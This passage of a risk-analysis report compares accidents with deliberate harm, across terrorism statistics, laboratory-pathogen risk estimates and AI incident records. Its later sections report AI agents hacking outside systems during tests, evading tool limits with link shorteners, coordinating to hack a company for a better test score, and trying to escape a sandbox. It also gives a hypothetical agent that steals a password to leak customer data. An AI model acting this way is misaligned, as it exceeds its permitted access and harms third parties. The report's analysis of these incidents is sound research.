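| Deaths (s) | Accidents above s, per year | Attacks above s, per year | More common |
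|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Accidents, 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | Accidents, 3.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 0.00032 | 0.001 | Attacks, 3.2 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | Attacks, 10 to 1 |

The two rates are equal when 10 × s^−1.5 = s^−1, which gives √s = 10 and so s = 100. The accident rate is higher than the attack rate below that size and lower above it.

Fifty years of perfect records would probably not show this reversal. They would contain about 500 accidents and 50 attacks, but on average only 0.5 of each with more than 100 deaths. There is a 37% chance that they would contain no event that deadly.

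Attacks outnumber accidents among the largest events, but they don't necessarily cause more harm overall. The mean accident kills three people, so accidents cause an expected 30 deaths a year. The formula gives no finite mean for attacks, but if deaths are capped at the world population of 8 billion, the mean attack kills about 24 people, and attacks cause fewer expected deaths than accidents. About half of those 24 deaths come from attacks that kill more than 100,000 people. Such attacks happen once in 100,000 years on average, so no historical record could confirm the estimate.

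An AI developer with 100 safety staff would assign 91 to accidents based on the number of events, 56 based on expected deaths, or 24 based on events that kill more than 1,000 people. To choose between these figures, the developer first has to decide whether it mainly wants to reduce total harm or prevent catastrophes.

### How large terrorist attacks get

The death tolls of real attacks have a heavy tail too. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 attacks worldwide that killed at least one person between 1968 and 2007. About 8% of them killed ten or more, and for these a power law with an exponent of 2.4 fitted the distribution of death tolls well. The matching exponent for the chance of exceeding a given death toll is 1.4, so that chance falls by a factor of about 25 when the toll is ten times as high.

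The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people. The next largest attack in the data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. To test whether the New York attack was a statistical outlier, Clauset and Woodard removed it from the data and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample, then calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. When the curve was one version of a power law, each deadly attack had a 0.0027% chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives 0.36 expected attacks of that size and about a 30% chance of at least one.

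The estimate rose to 35% when the size at which the tail begins was allowed to vary. Two other types of curve fitted the data about as well but gave 19% and 11%. The published range of 11% to 35% reflects the choice of curve, and uncertainty within each curve widens it to between 6% and 67%. Under every curve, an attack of this size was plausible. Data ending in 1998 gave similar results, so an analyst could have reached this conclusion before the attack.

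Counts of small events can therefore help to predict large ones of the same kind. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance of another terrorist attack as large as the 2001 attack on New York between 2012 and 2021. Their estimates were 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000 and 64–94% with 10,000.

These forecasts assume that small and large attacks come from the same process. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that a single distribution fitted both. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed roughly constant. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) cites this kind of regularity as a reason to think that data on much smaller attacks can yield accurate estimates for large ones.

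In a discussion of the paper, the statistician Gentry White (2013) doubted that probabilities over such long periods are useful or that history alone can predict rare events. His objection applies more strongly to the forecasts than to the estimate for 1968 to 2007, because the forecasts also assume that the causes of terrorism will stay much the same.

Some kinds of attack have heavier tails than others. International attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, made up only 12% of the data, but their tail was so heavy that Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48% chance of at least one as large as the one in New York. Chemical and biological attacks also had a heavy tail, but it did not make up for how rare they were at every size. If kinds of attack differ this much, an analyst has no reason to assume that the ratio of accidents to attacks is the same for small and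 large events.

### What a clean record can show

Many records contain no catastrophes. If catastrophes happen independently at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^−rn, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. An analyst who has seen none in n years can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n a year. The earlier limit of three thefts from American laboratories came from the same rule.

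After fifty years without a catastrophe, the rate could still be about 6% a year, or one every 17 years, and after only three such years it could be as high as one a year. If a fifty-year record contains neither a catastrophic accident nor a catastrophic attack, each rate could be anywhere from zero to about 6% a year, so the ratio between them could take any value.

This reasoning applies to infections as well as years. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports 11 laboratory infections in the United States between 2004 and 2010, none of which spread to anyone else. With only 11 cases, the chance that an infection spreads could still be as high as 24%. It could be higher for influenza, because none of the 11 infections involved a virus.

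The virologist Ron Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, wrote that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded releases, a claim that depends on not counting the 1977 epidemic. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) had already argued that even a clean record would not justify complacency. The rule of three supports this argument, since 100 years without a release are consistent with a rate as high as about 3% a year. That is close to the rate of natural influenza pandemics, which Fouchier puts at one every 30 years.

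### The dispute over a laboratory-caused pandemic

Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it has killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

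That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, defended the pause with an estimate of expected deaths. They calculated it in four steps:

1. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory each year.
2. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying this by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory each year.
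3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and a new strain might kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected.
4. With about 7 billion people in the world, each laboratory-year would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, but their own inputs imply a low end of about 17 million. Their final figure of 2,000 expected deaths also fits a toll of about 20 million, so the 2 million looks like a slip.

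Fouchier started from the same American reports and concluded that a worker at Erasmus MC would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. He calculated the risk per worker and assumed that ten people had access to the laboratory. The table converts his figures to the risk per laboratory.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections in the American reports | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 70,000 worker-years |
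| Chance of infection per laboratory each year | 0.2% | 0.014% |
| Extra containment and training | Not counted | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | Not counted | Divide by about 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an incident | Not counted | Divide by 5 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 5–60% before adjustment |
| Treated workers give off less virus | Not counted | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | Not counted | Divide by 100 |
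| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Not counted | Divide by 2 |
| Result | One pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Less than one infection with onward spread in 33 billion years |

The two results differ by a factor of roughly 40 million. The different readings of the incident reports account for a factor of only 14. The remaining factor of almost three million comes from Fouchier's adjustments for the safeguards and the virus. Three of these adjustments are round numbers (10, 100 and 100) that together lower the estimate 100,000-fold.

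Fouchier based his starting figure on the fact that none of the reported infections involved a virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) replied that seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. Under the rule for zero events, the upper limit is three in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is close to their own figure of 0.2%. They added that the true limit must be higher because some of those laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked only with bacteria.

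Lipsitch and Inglesby also called the factor of ten for better containment arbitrary. Fouchier (2015), answering separate criticism from Lynn Klotz, agreed that it was an assumption that needed further analysis. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and drugs would reduce the virus a worker gives off by a factor of five to eight, not 100. They also noted that many workers in the American data had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so a further reduction for these measures would count their benefit twice.

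A more general problem is that Fouchier multiplied the safeguards together as if each worked independently of the others. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the incident. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine can reduce the overall risk by a factor of at most ten, however well it works in the other nine cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which dangerous material left high containment because staff thought it was harmless. Better equipment in the original laboratory would not have protected the people who received the material.

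The two sides also disagreed about severity. Fouchier thought a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people, and noted that no ferrets infected through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there were only six such ferrets, so the true death rate could be as high as 46%. They also pointed out that scientists had justified the experiments as a way to predict which viruses could spread between people. If ferret results are a poor guide to human spread, the experiments are less useful as well as less dangerous.

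Klotz (2019) repeated the calculation with more data in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, counting only infections that laboratories had failed to detect or report promptly, because an infected worker could then carry the virus home. Reports to the Federal Select Agent Program from 2003 to 2017 contained ten clear cases over 4,067 facility-years, or 0.25% per facility each year. At least 14 facilities were doing the most worrying influenza research. At that rate, the chance of at least one release from 14 facilities over five years was 1 − (1 − 0.00246)^70, or about 16%. Klotz assumed that a release had a 15% chance of starting a pandemic, which gives about a 2.5% chance of a pandemic over the five years.

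That is about 0.04% per facility each year, within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Klotz's estimate of expected deaths depends much more on how lethal the virus is. For the same chance of a pandemic, each facility would cause an expected 8,700 deaths a year if the virus had a death rate like that of the 1918 pandemic. That is 80 times the 109 expected deaths if the toll were like that of seasonal influenza.

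The estimated risk also depends on which incident data are used. Reports to the National Institutes of Health gave an infection rate of 1.6% to 2.8% per facility each year, five to ten times the rate in the select agent reports. Klotz could not explain the difference but suggested that workers might take less care with less dangerous germs. If Fouchier's factor of ten were correct, the five-year chance of a release would fall from 16% to 1.7%. Klotz doubted it because human error caused between 67% and 79% of incidents and most of Fouchier's safeguards were mechanical.

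Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different amounts of research:

- Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated a 5% to 27% chance of a pandemic over ten years from laboratories working with potential pandemic germs.
- The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in an assessment for the American government, put the chance from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.
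- Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, argue that the total risk is probably higher than Klotz's 2.5%, because Klotz covered only one type of pathogen and the number of high-containment laboratories has grown.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated what happens after one laboratory worker catches a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of these infections grew into outbreaks of at least 50 cases. Weekly testing reduced this to 20–30%, depending on test accuracy and how quickly infected workers isolated. People who disagree about how often infections happen can still use this finding, because the percentage reduction is the same whatever the infection rate.

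Rozell (2015) reviewed the early estimates in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* and doubted that another calculation would settle the dispute. Some researchers measured risk per laboratory and others per worker. They also disagreed about what counted as evidence. Fouchier dismissed the CDC incidents because they caused no infections or involved different germs or laboratories, while the critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail.

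Rozell also agreed with Fouchier that expected deaths can be a poor guide to decisions. A 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected toll, but a government might reasonably treat them very differently.

### Whether intent makes events worse

Attackers can choose the place, time and weapon that will do the most damage, so we might expect the average attack to do more harm than the average accident. In the American fire data, for example, deliberate home fires killed more than twice as many people per fire as other fires.

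With a contagious virus, intent could raise the death toll in at least two ways. An attacker could release the virus in many places. If each release had Klotz's 15% chance of starting a pandemic, ten independent releases would have an 80% chance of starting at least one, about five times as high. An attacker could also choose a deadlier strain. A strain that killed 60% of the people it infected would cause 60 times as many deaths as one that killed 1%, if both spread equally well. Once a particular virus is spreading widely, though, its death toll depends on how contagious and lethal it is, regardless of whether someone released it deliberately or by accident.

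Attackers also often fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did with anthrax, or want to do only limited harm, as the Rajneeshee group apparently did. Clauset and Woodard studied only attacks that killed someone, and about 92% of those killed fewer than ten people. The largest biological event since 1975, the influenza epidemic of 1977, was probably not an attack.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the government's risk assessment of laboratory-made viruses to include misuse as well as accidents. An insider could steal a strain, or someone elsewhere could recreate it from published methods. They thought such misuse was very unlikely but could have very severe consequences.

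Gryphon assessed accidents quantitatively but misuse only semi-quantitatively (Casagrande 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). It concluded that the two risks were about equally serious, so *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled the accident estimate to cover both. An AI developer that divided 100 safety staff on this basis would assign 50 to accidents, compared with 92 based on Manheim and Lewis's count of pathogen exposures. The equal split takes severity into account, but it relies on expert judgment rather than recorded events.

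Some precautions reduce both accidental and intentional harm. Rozell recommends *inherent safety*, an engineering principle that favours removing a hazard over managing it. Keeping sparks away from an explosive prevents accidents but does little to stop an attacker, who can bring a lighter. Replacing the explosive with a harmless material prevents both accidents and attacks. After a 2014 incident in which CDC workers may have come into contact with live anthrax, the agency noted in its review that the experiment could have used a harmless strain.

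## What do AI incident records show so far?

Planners now have incident records for AI, so they do not have to rely entirely on accident-to-misuse ratios from laboratories, chemical plants and older software. In the main public database, accidents outnumber deliberate harms by only about 1.3 to one, compared with 10.8 to one in Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures. AI developers have also begun to publish incidents from their own tests, and most of these incidents involve actions that no person intended.

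### How a case enters the database

The nonprofit AI Incident Database has collected reports of harms and near misses involving AI since November 2020. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publishing it. Reporting is voluntary, and most of the evidence comes from the press. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counted more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year.

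*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024, and one of them had submitted 23%. The most common sources were American and British publications, led by the *Guardian*. If one frequent contributor became interested in deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices), the balance of accidents and misuse in the database could change.

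Researchers at MIT use a language model to label the incidents because there are too many for people to read closely. According to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the model uses the raw reports to label each incident's cause, intent, subject and severity, among other things.

### What counts as intentional

The AI Incident Database publishes MIT's model-assigned labels for 988 incidents. The model labelled 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. It also sorted the incidents by subject. It placed 283 under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Another 219 involved discrimination or toxic content, and 109 involved misinformation.

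Some of the 416 intentional incidents are not misuse. Under MIT's definition, harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, even if nobody wanted to hurt anyone. If an online shop adjusts its search rankings to favour its own products, the harm to rival sellers could count as intentional even if the shop only wanted more sales. At least 133 of the 416 fall outside the malicious-actors subject, which has only 283 incidents. That subject is also broad, since it includes using AI to plagiarise schoolwork.

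The labels for cause raise another doubt. The model labeled a human as the main cause of 281 incidents, an AI system as the main cause of 699, and something else as the main cause of the other eight. At least 127 incidents must therefore be labeled both "intentional" and "AI". Some of these may be scams in which the model attributed the incident to the fake video instead of the scammer.

The accident-to-misuse ratio depends on which labels an analyst uses. The last column shows how many of 100 safety staff an AI developer would assign to accidents under each set of labels.

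| Counted as accidents | Counted as misuse | Accidents | Misuse | Ratio | Staff on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional incidents | Intentional incidents | 560 | 416 | 1.3 | 57 |
| System failures | Malicious actors | 261 | 283 | 0.9 | 48 |
| Every subject except malicious actors | Malicious actors | 705 | 283 | 2.5 | 71 |

The ratio of 0.9 leaves out many accidents, such as biased decisions and false information. The ratio of 2.5 counts every privacy and discrimination case as an accident, including deliberate ones. The intent labels come closest to separating accidents from misuse, although they define intent broadly.

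### The growing share of deliberate harm

MIT found that the share of incidents labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose each year, while the share involving unreliable or incapable systems fell. Reports about systems that generate video, voices or images have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total.

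Intentional incidents make up 42% of the 988 incidents with published labels. MIT's later summary of the full database puts the share at about half. That would lower the ratio of accidents to intentional harms from 1.3 to about one. Unless MIT changed many of the older labels, well over half of the newly added incidents must have been intentional. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake video.

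Some of this increase is probably real, since image and voice generators have made impersonation easier. But the recorded trend matches the real one only if the share of incidents that get reported has stayed constant, and Hoffmann gives a reason to doubt that it has. The database depends on journalists, who favour striking stories and topics of current debate, and much of the recent debate has been about people misusing generative AI. Less striking accidents may be missing. MIT itself describes the patterns as indicative and in need of further analysis.

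The database could also undercount misuse as it becomes more common. A newspaper might cover the first deepfake scam in a city but not the five-hundredth. Mengesha and colleagues think sexual deepfakes are now common enough for population surveys to measure them better than incident reports can. They couldn't tell whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure. They did classify fraud with cloned voices, but only by using a rough count of potential targets instead of the number of people scammers had approached.

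### How reliable are the labels?

MIT tested the labels in a pilot study. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. MIT compared these with the labels from eight language models, including the one the tracker was using.

The two people often disagreed about severity. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". It was 0.56 for each incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. A few severe events can account for most of the harm, so planners would want to weight incidents by severity, but these ratings are too inconsistent for them to do that with much confidence.

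The models did better on cause, intent and timing, which MIT scored together. All eight matched the consensus more often than the two people had matched each other. The combined score is weak evidence of accuracy on intent, because it includes timing, which is easy to label. In the full set, 958 of the 988 incidents happened after the AI system's release. The pilot tested only ten labels for intent, so one mistake would lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

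The comparison also favoured the models, because MIT compared each model with the consensus but compared the two people with each other. Suppose two people agree on 80% of labels and the consensus always matches one of them when they differ. Each person then matches the consensus 90% of the time on average. A model that matched it 85% of the time would beat the 80% baseline but make more mistakes than the two people do on average.

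Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on EU risk levels less than would be expected by chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human baseline on every type of label. But MIT developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so they may work less well on others. MIT plans a larger study and will then relabel the whole database, which could change the published counts.

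Moderate labelling errors would affect the ratio less than the choice of definition does. If 10% of the incidents labelled intentional were really accidents, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 1.6. If 10% of those labelled unintentional were really deliberate, the ratio would fall to 1.1.

### Six ways that AI causes harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classified incidents from the same database without using MIT's labels. Hoffmann drew on more than 200 cases that CSET had already examined in detail and identified six mechanisms of harm.

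| Mechanism | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Intentional | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Intentional | State-sponsored hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems | Intentional | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules |
| AI failures | Unintentional | An algorithm that miscalculated home care for disabled people in Arkansas |
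| Failures of human oversight | Unintentional | Visa cancellations in the UK based on faulty voice recognition |
| Integration harm | Unintentional | Starbucks scheduling software that gave workers unpredictable hours |

In the visa case, a testing company used software to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers, who were supposed to catch its mistakes, still declared more than half of those tests invalid. Better software would have helped, and so would reviewers who questioned such an implausible result.

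Hoffmann then applied the six mechanisms to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, someone had used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause harm. An AI developer would need to know which, because safeguards on its own model don't stop people from using a different one.

Most of the 200 incidents were classified as unintentional, partly because Hoffmann's rule for borderline cases treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between innocent mistakes and deliberate harm. This report counts carelessness as accidental, so the rule is reasonable for negligent developers, but it would misclassify a developer who hid a harmful purpose.

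Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments by security researchers that harmed nobody, so an analyst should not count them as misuse.

### One entry can stand for thousands of people

Mengesha and colleagues show in a case study that a count of entries is a poor guide to the number of people affected. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

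The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person who died by suicide. It had 12 for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests, and three were broad accounts of the problem, such as an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Almost the entire increase in cases from 2024 came from two of these broad accounts.

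A second database, run by the OECD, had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and broad accounts, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The nearly tenfold increase in the raw counts came largely from repeated news coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the true number of harmful conversations in the United States. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to American users of all the main chatbots and multiplied the result by the share of poor responses, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year.

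| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third, but the total number of harmful responses grew. The estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they count poor responses rather than injuries.

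Nobody intended the poor responses, so they count as accidents. Adding 4 million of them to the 560 unintentional incidents would make misuse a tiny share of the total. But the database's 193 entries on fraud, scams and manipulation also represent an unknown number of victims, so adjusting only the accident count would be misleading.

The case study also shows that reporting rates can change within a year. The database had 0.8 entries per million harmful conversations in 2024 and three per million in 2025. If the estimates are right, coverage of this kind of accident became 3.6 times as thorough. The intentional share still rose that year, which suggests that coverage of misuse also grew, misuse itself grew, or both.

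### What developers disclose

AI developers keep transcripts of what their models do, so they can see events that newspapers never report. But their reports on misuse and on unintended actions are hard to combine into a ratio, as are the separate lists of laboratory accidents and biological attacks.

Misuse reports cover customers whom a company has caught. Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and other deception. Verizon's study with Anthropic covered 793 malicious users. Such reports can show what attackers try to do, but they omit anyone who avoided detection or ran a downloadable model on their own computer. They also include no accidents to compare with the misuse.

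Reports on unintended actions have the opposite gap, because they come mainly from companies' own tests and internal use, where there are no malicious customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

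Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth in transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by a first scan, and found no other cases as severe.

Unlike the press-based database, these searches measure exposure, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are included. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The larger set includes many tests unrelated to hacking, and probably many in which Claude had no way to reach the internet. The lower rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger of a hacking test with internet access.

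Another test produced a far higher rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. These conditions differ too much from ordinary use for the 21% rate to apply to customers' conversations.

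In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites. Claude had done four kinds of things:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for reading web pages

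Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, which makes that judgement harder for outsiders to check.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because of problems with its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In an earlier case, which chief executive Sam Altman called the most severe the company had seen, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The pause shows how seriously OpenAI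 took these failures, but it is not evidence about whether they are more common than misuse.

The published cases are a small part of what developers are examining. Sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many were not public, and most were not known to have caused harm. Some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, the task was impossible to complete without escaping a restricted environment, and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs.

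Adding 20,000 of these incidents to the 560 unintentional ones in the AI Incident Database would raise the ratio of accidents to intentional harms from 1.3 to about 49. The comparison would be unfair even if all of them counted as accidents, which is disputed, because it would set near misses against mostly completed acts of misuse. A fair comparison would also count failed attempts at misuse, such as every request for help with a crime that a model refused.

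Both companies have since reduced the opportunity for such incidents. OpenAI no longer lets its frontier models access the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The number of incidents in tests should therefore fall even if the models behave no better.

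New laws will fill some of the gaps, but most of the reports won't be public. Mengesha and colleagues explain that California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that takes effect in 2027, require a handful of developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the reports to be public. The EU requires a wider range of companies to report serious incidents, but has no mandate to combine or publish the reports. The state laws also leave out ordinary fraud. Fraud, scams and manipulation make up 193 of the 283 malicious-actor incidents in the AI Incident Database, so official records in those states could miss most of the misuse that the press reports.

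## Is harm from a misaligned AI an accident?

Some incidents that AI developers have disclosed, such as agents breaking into outside systems during tests, are hard to count as either accidents or misuse. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI agent to finish a sales report overnight. The agent needs figures from a customer database that it has no permission to open. It finds an employee's password in an old file, logs in, and pastes thousands of customers' private details into a report that goes to outside partners.

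Nobody at the company or the AI's developer intended the agent's action, so it is both an accident under the definition used here and a case of misalignment. But it differs from a chemical leak, which stops when an engineer closes the leaking valve. If the company deletes the password file, the agent may look for another way in.

*Proposal*, the forum post that recommends calling unaligned AI an accident risk, compares it to heavy machinery. The comparison is appealing partly because society already has strict standards for dangerous machines, and a designer's good intentions don't satisfy them. One commenter objected that a powerful system that chooses to destroy humanity "sounds like war", because the frightening part is the enemy's agency. The sales report case involves both carelessness and agency, since somebody left a password in a file and the agent took advantage of it.

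### From two categories to three

Researchers have classed misalignment as an accident since at least *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues counted any harm that follows from a badly specified objective as an accident. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. The robot pursues its objective effectively, and the fault lies with the designer who wrote it. Amodei and colleagues preferred practical cases like this because they thought discussing superintelligent agents led to needless speculation.

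Three years later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the accident and misuse categories both focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which means examining how incentives and competition made the harm likely. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They think that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same.

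Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians think the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, which helped turn a crisis into a war.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that structural causes can also contribute to accidents and misuse. Suppose the developer of the sales agent had loosened its safeguards because a rival's agent finished more tasks. The leak would still be an accident, but competition would be one of its causes.

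### The dispute over the word "accident"

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued against dividing AI risk into accident and misuse. Krueger thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In Krueger's view, "misuse" is the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though many people would accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Krueger thinks "accident" is the wrong word for taking that risk, because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and excuses people who should have known better.

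In the comments, Rob Bensinger defended the split as a natural division between outcomes developers intended and outcomes they did not. By this test, a would-be dictator who builds an AI and loses control of it has caused an accident, because the dictator's plans made no difference to the result. Steven Byrnes added that people are often blamed for accidents, as when a driver closes their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop. President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" also assigned plenty of blame.

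Byrnes still agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. If two countries fight a war using AI and everyone dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their designers asked without anybody misusing them. Krueger replied that the designers would hardly have intended that outcome, so even the line between intended and unintended behaviour is unclear. Byrnes accepted that such cases exist but thought they were exceptions.

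Much of this dispute is about connotations. If accidents include carelessness and broken rules, reckless deployment is an accident, even if it is blameworthy. The more important disagreement is about remedies. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's safety plan, commented that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that people would then just ask developers to be more careful, while competition kept pushing them to be less careful. A count of past accidents can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show why people were careless.

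### Sorting harm by adversary

The DeepMind plan avoids the word "accident" and asks who, if anyone, is the adversary. Shah and colleagues distinguish four areas:

- **Misuse:** the user is the adversary, and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system is the adversary, and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** there is no adversary, and the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
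- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or systems interact to cause harm, and no single one is at fault.

These areas can overlap. A misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for a system to "know" something. Shah and colleagues say a system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model can't put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone who, unknown to the chatbot, is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake because the cause of the harm lies outside the system. In the sales example, an agent that opened the database despite instructions not to would be misaligned, while an agent that had no way to learn of the restriction would have made a mistake.

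This test is hard to apply to real events. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It later reclassified the break-ins as misalignment, partly because one model kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the target was real.

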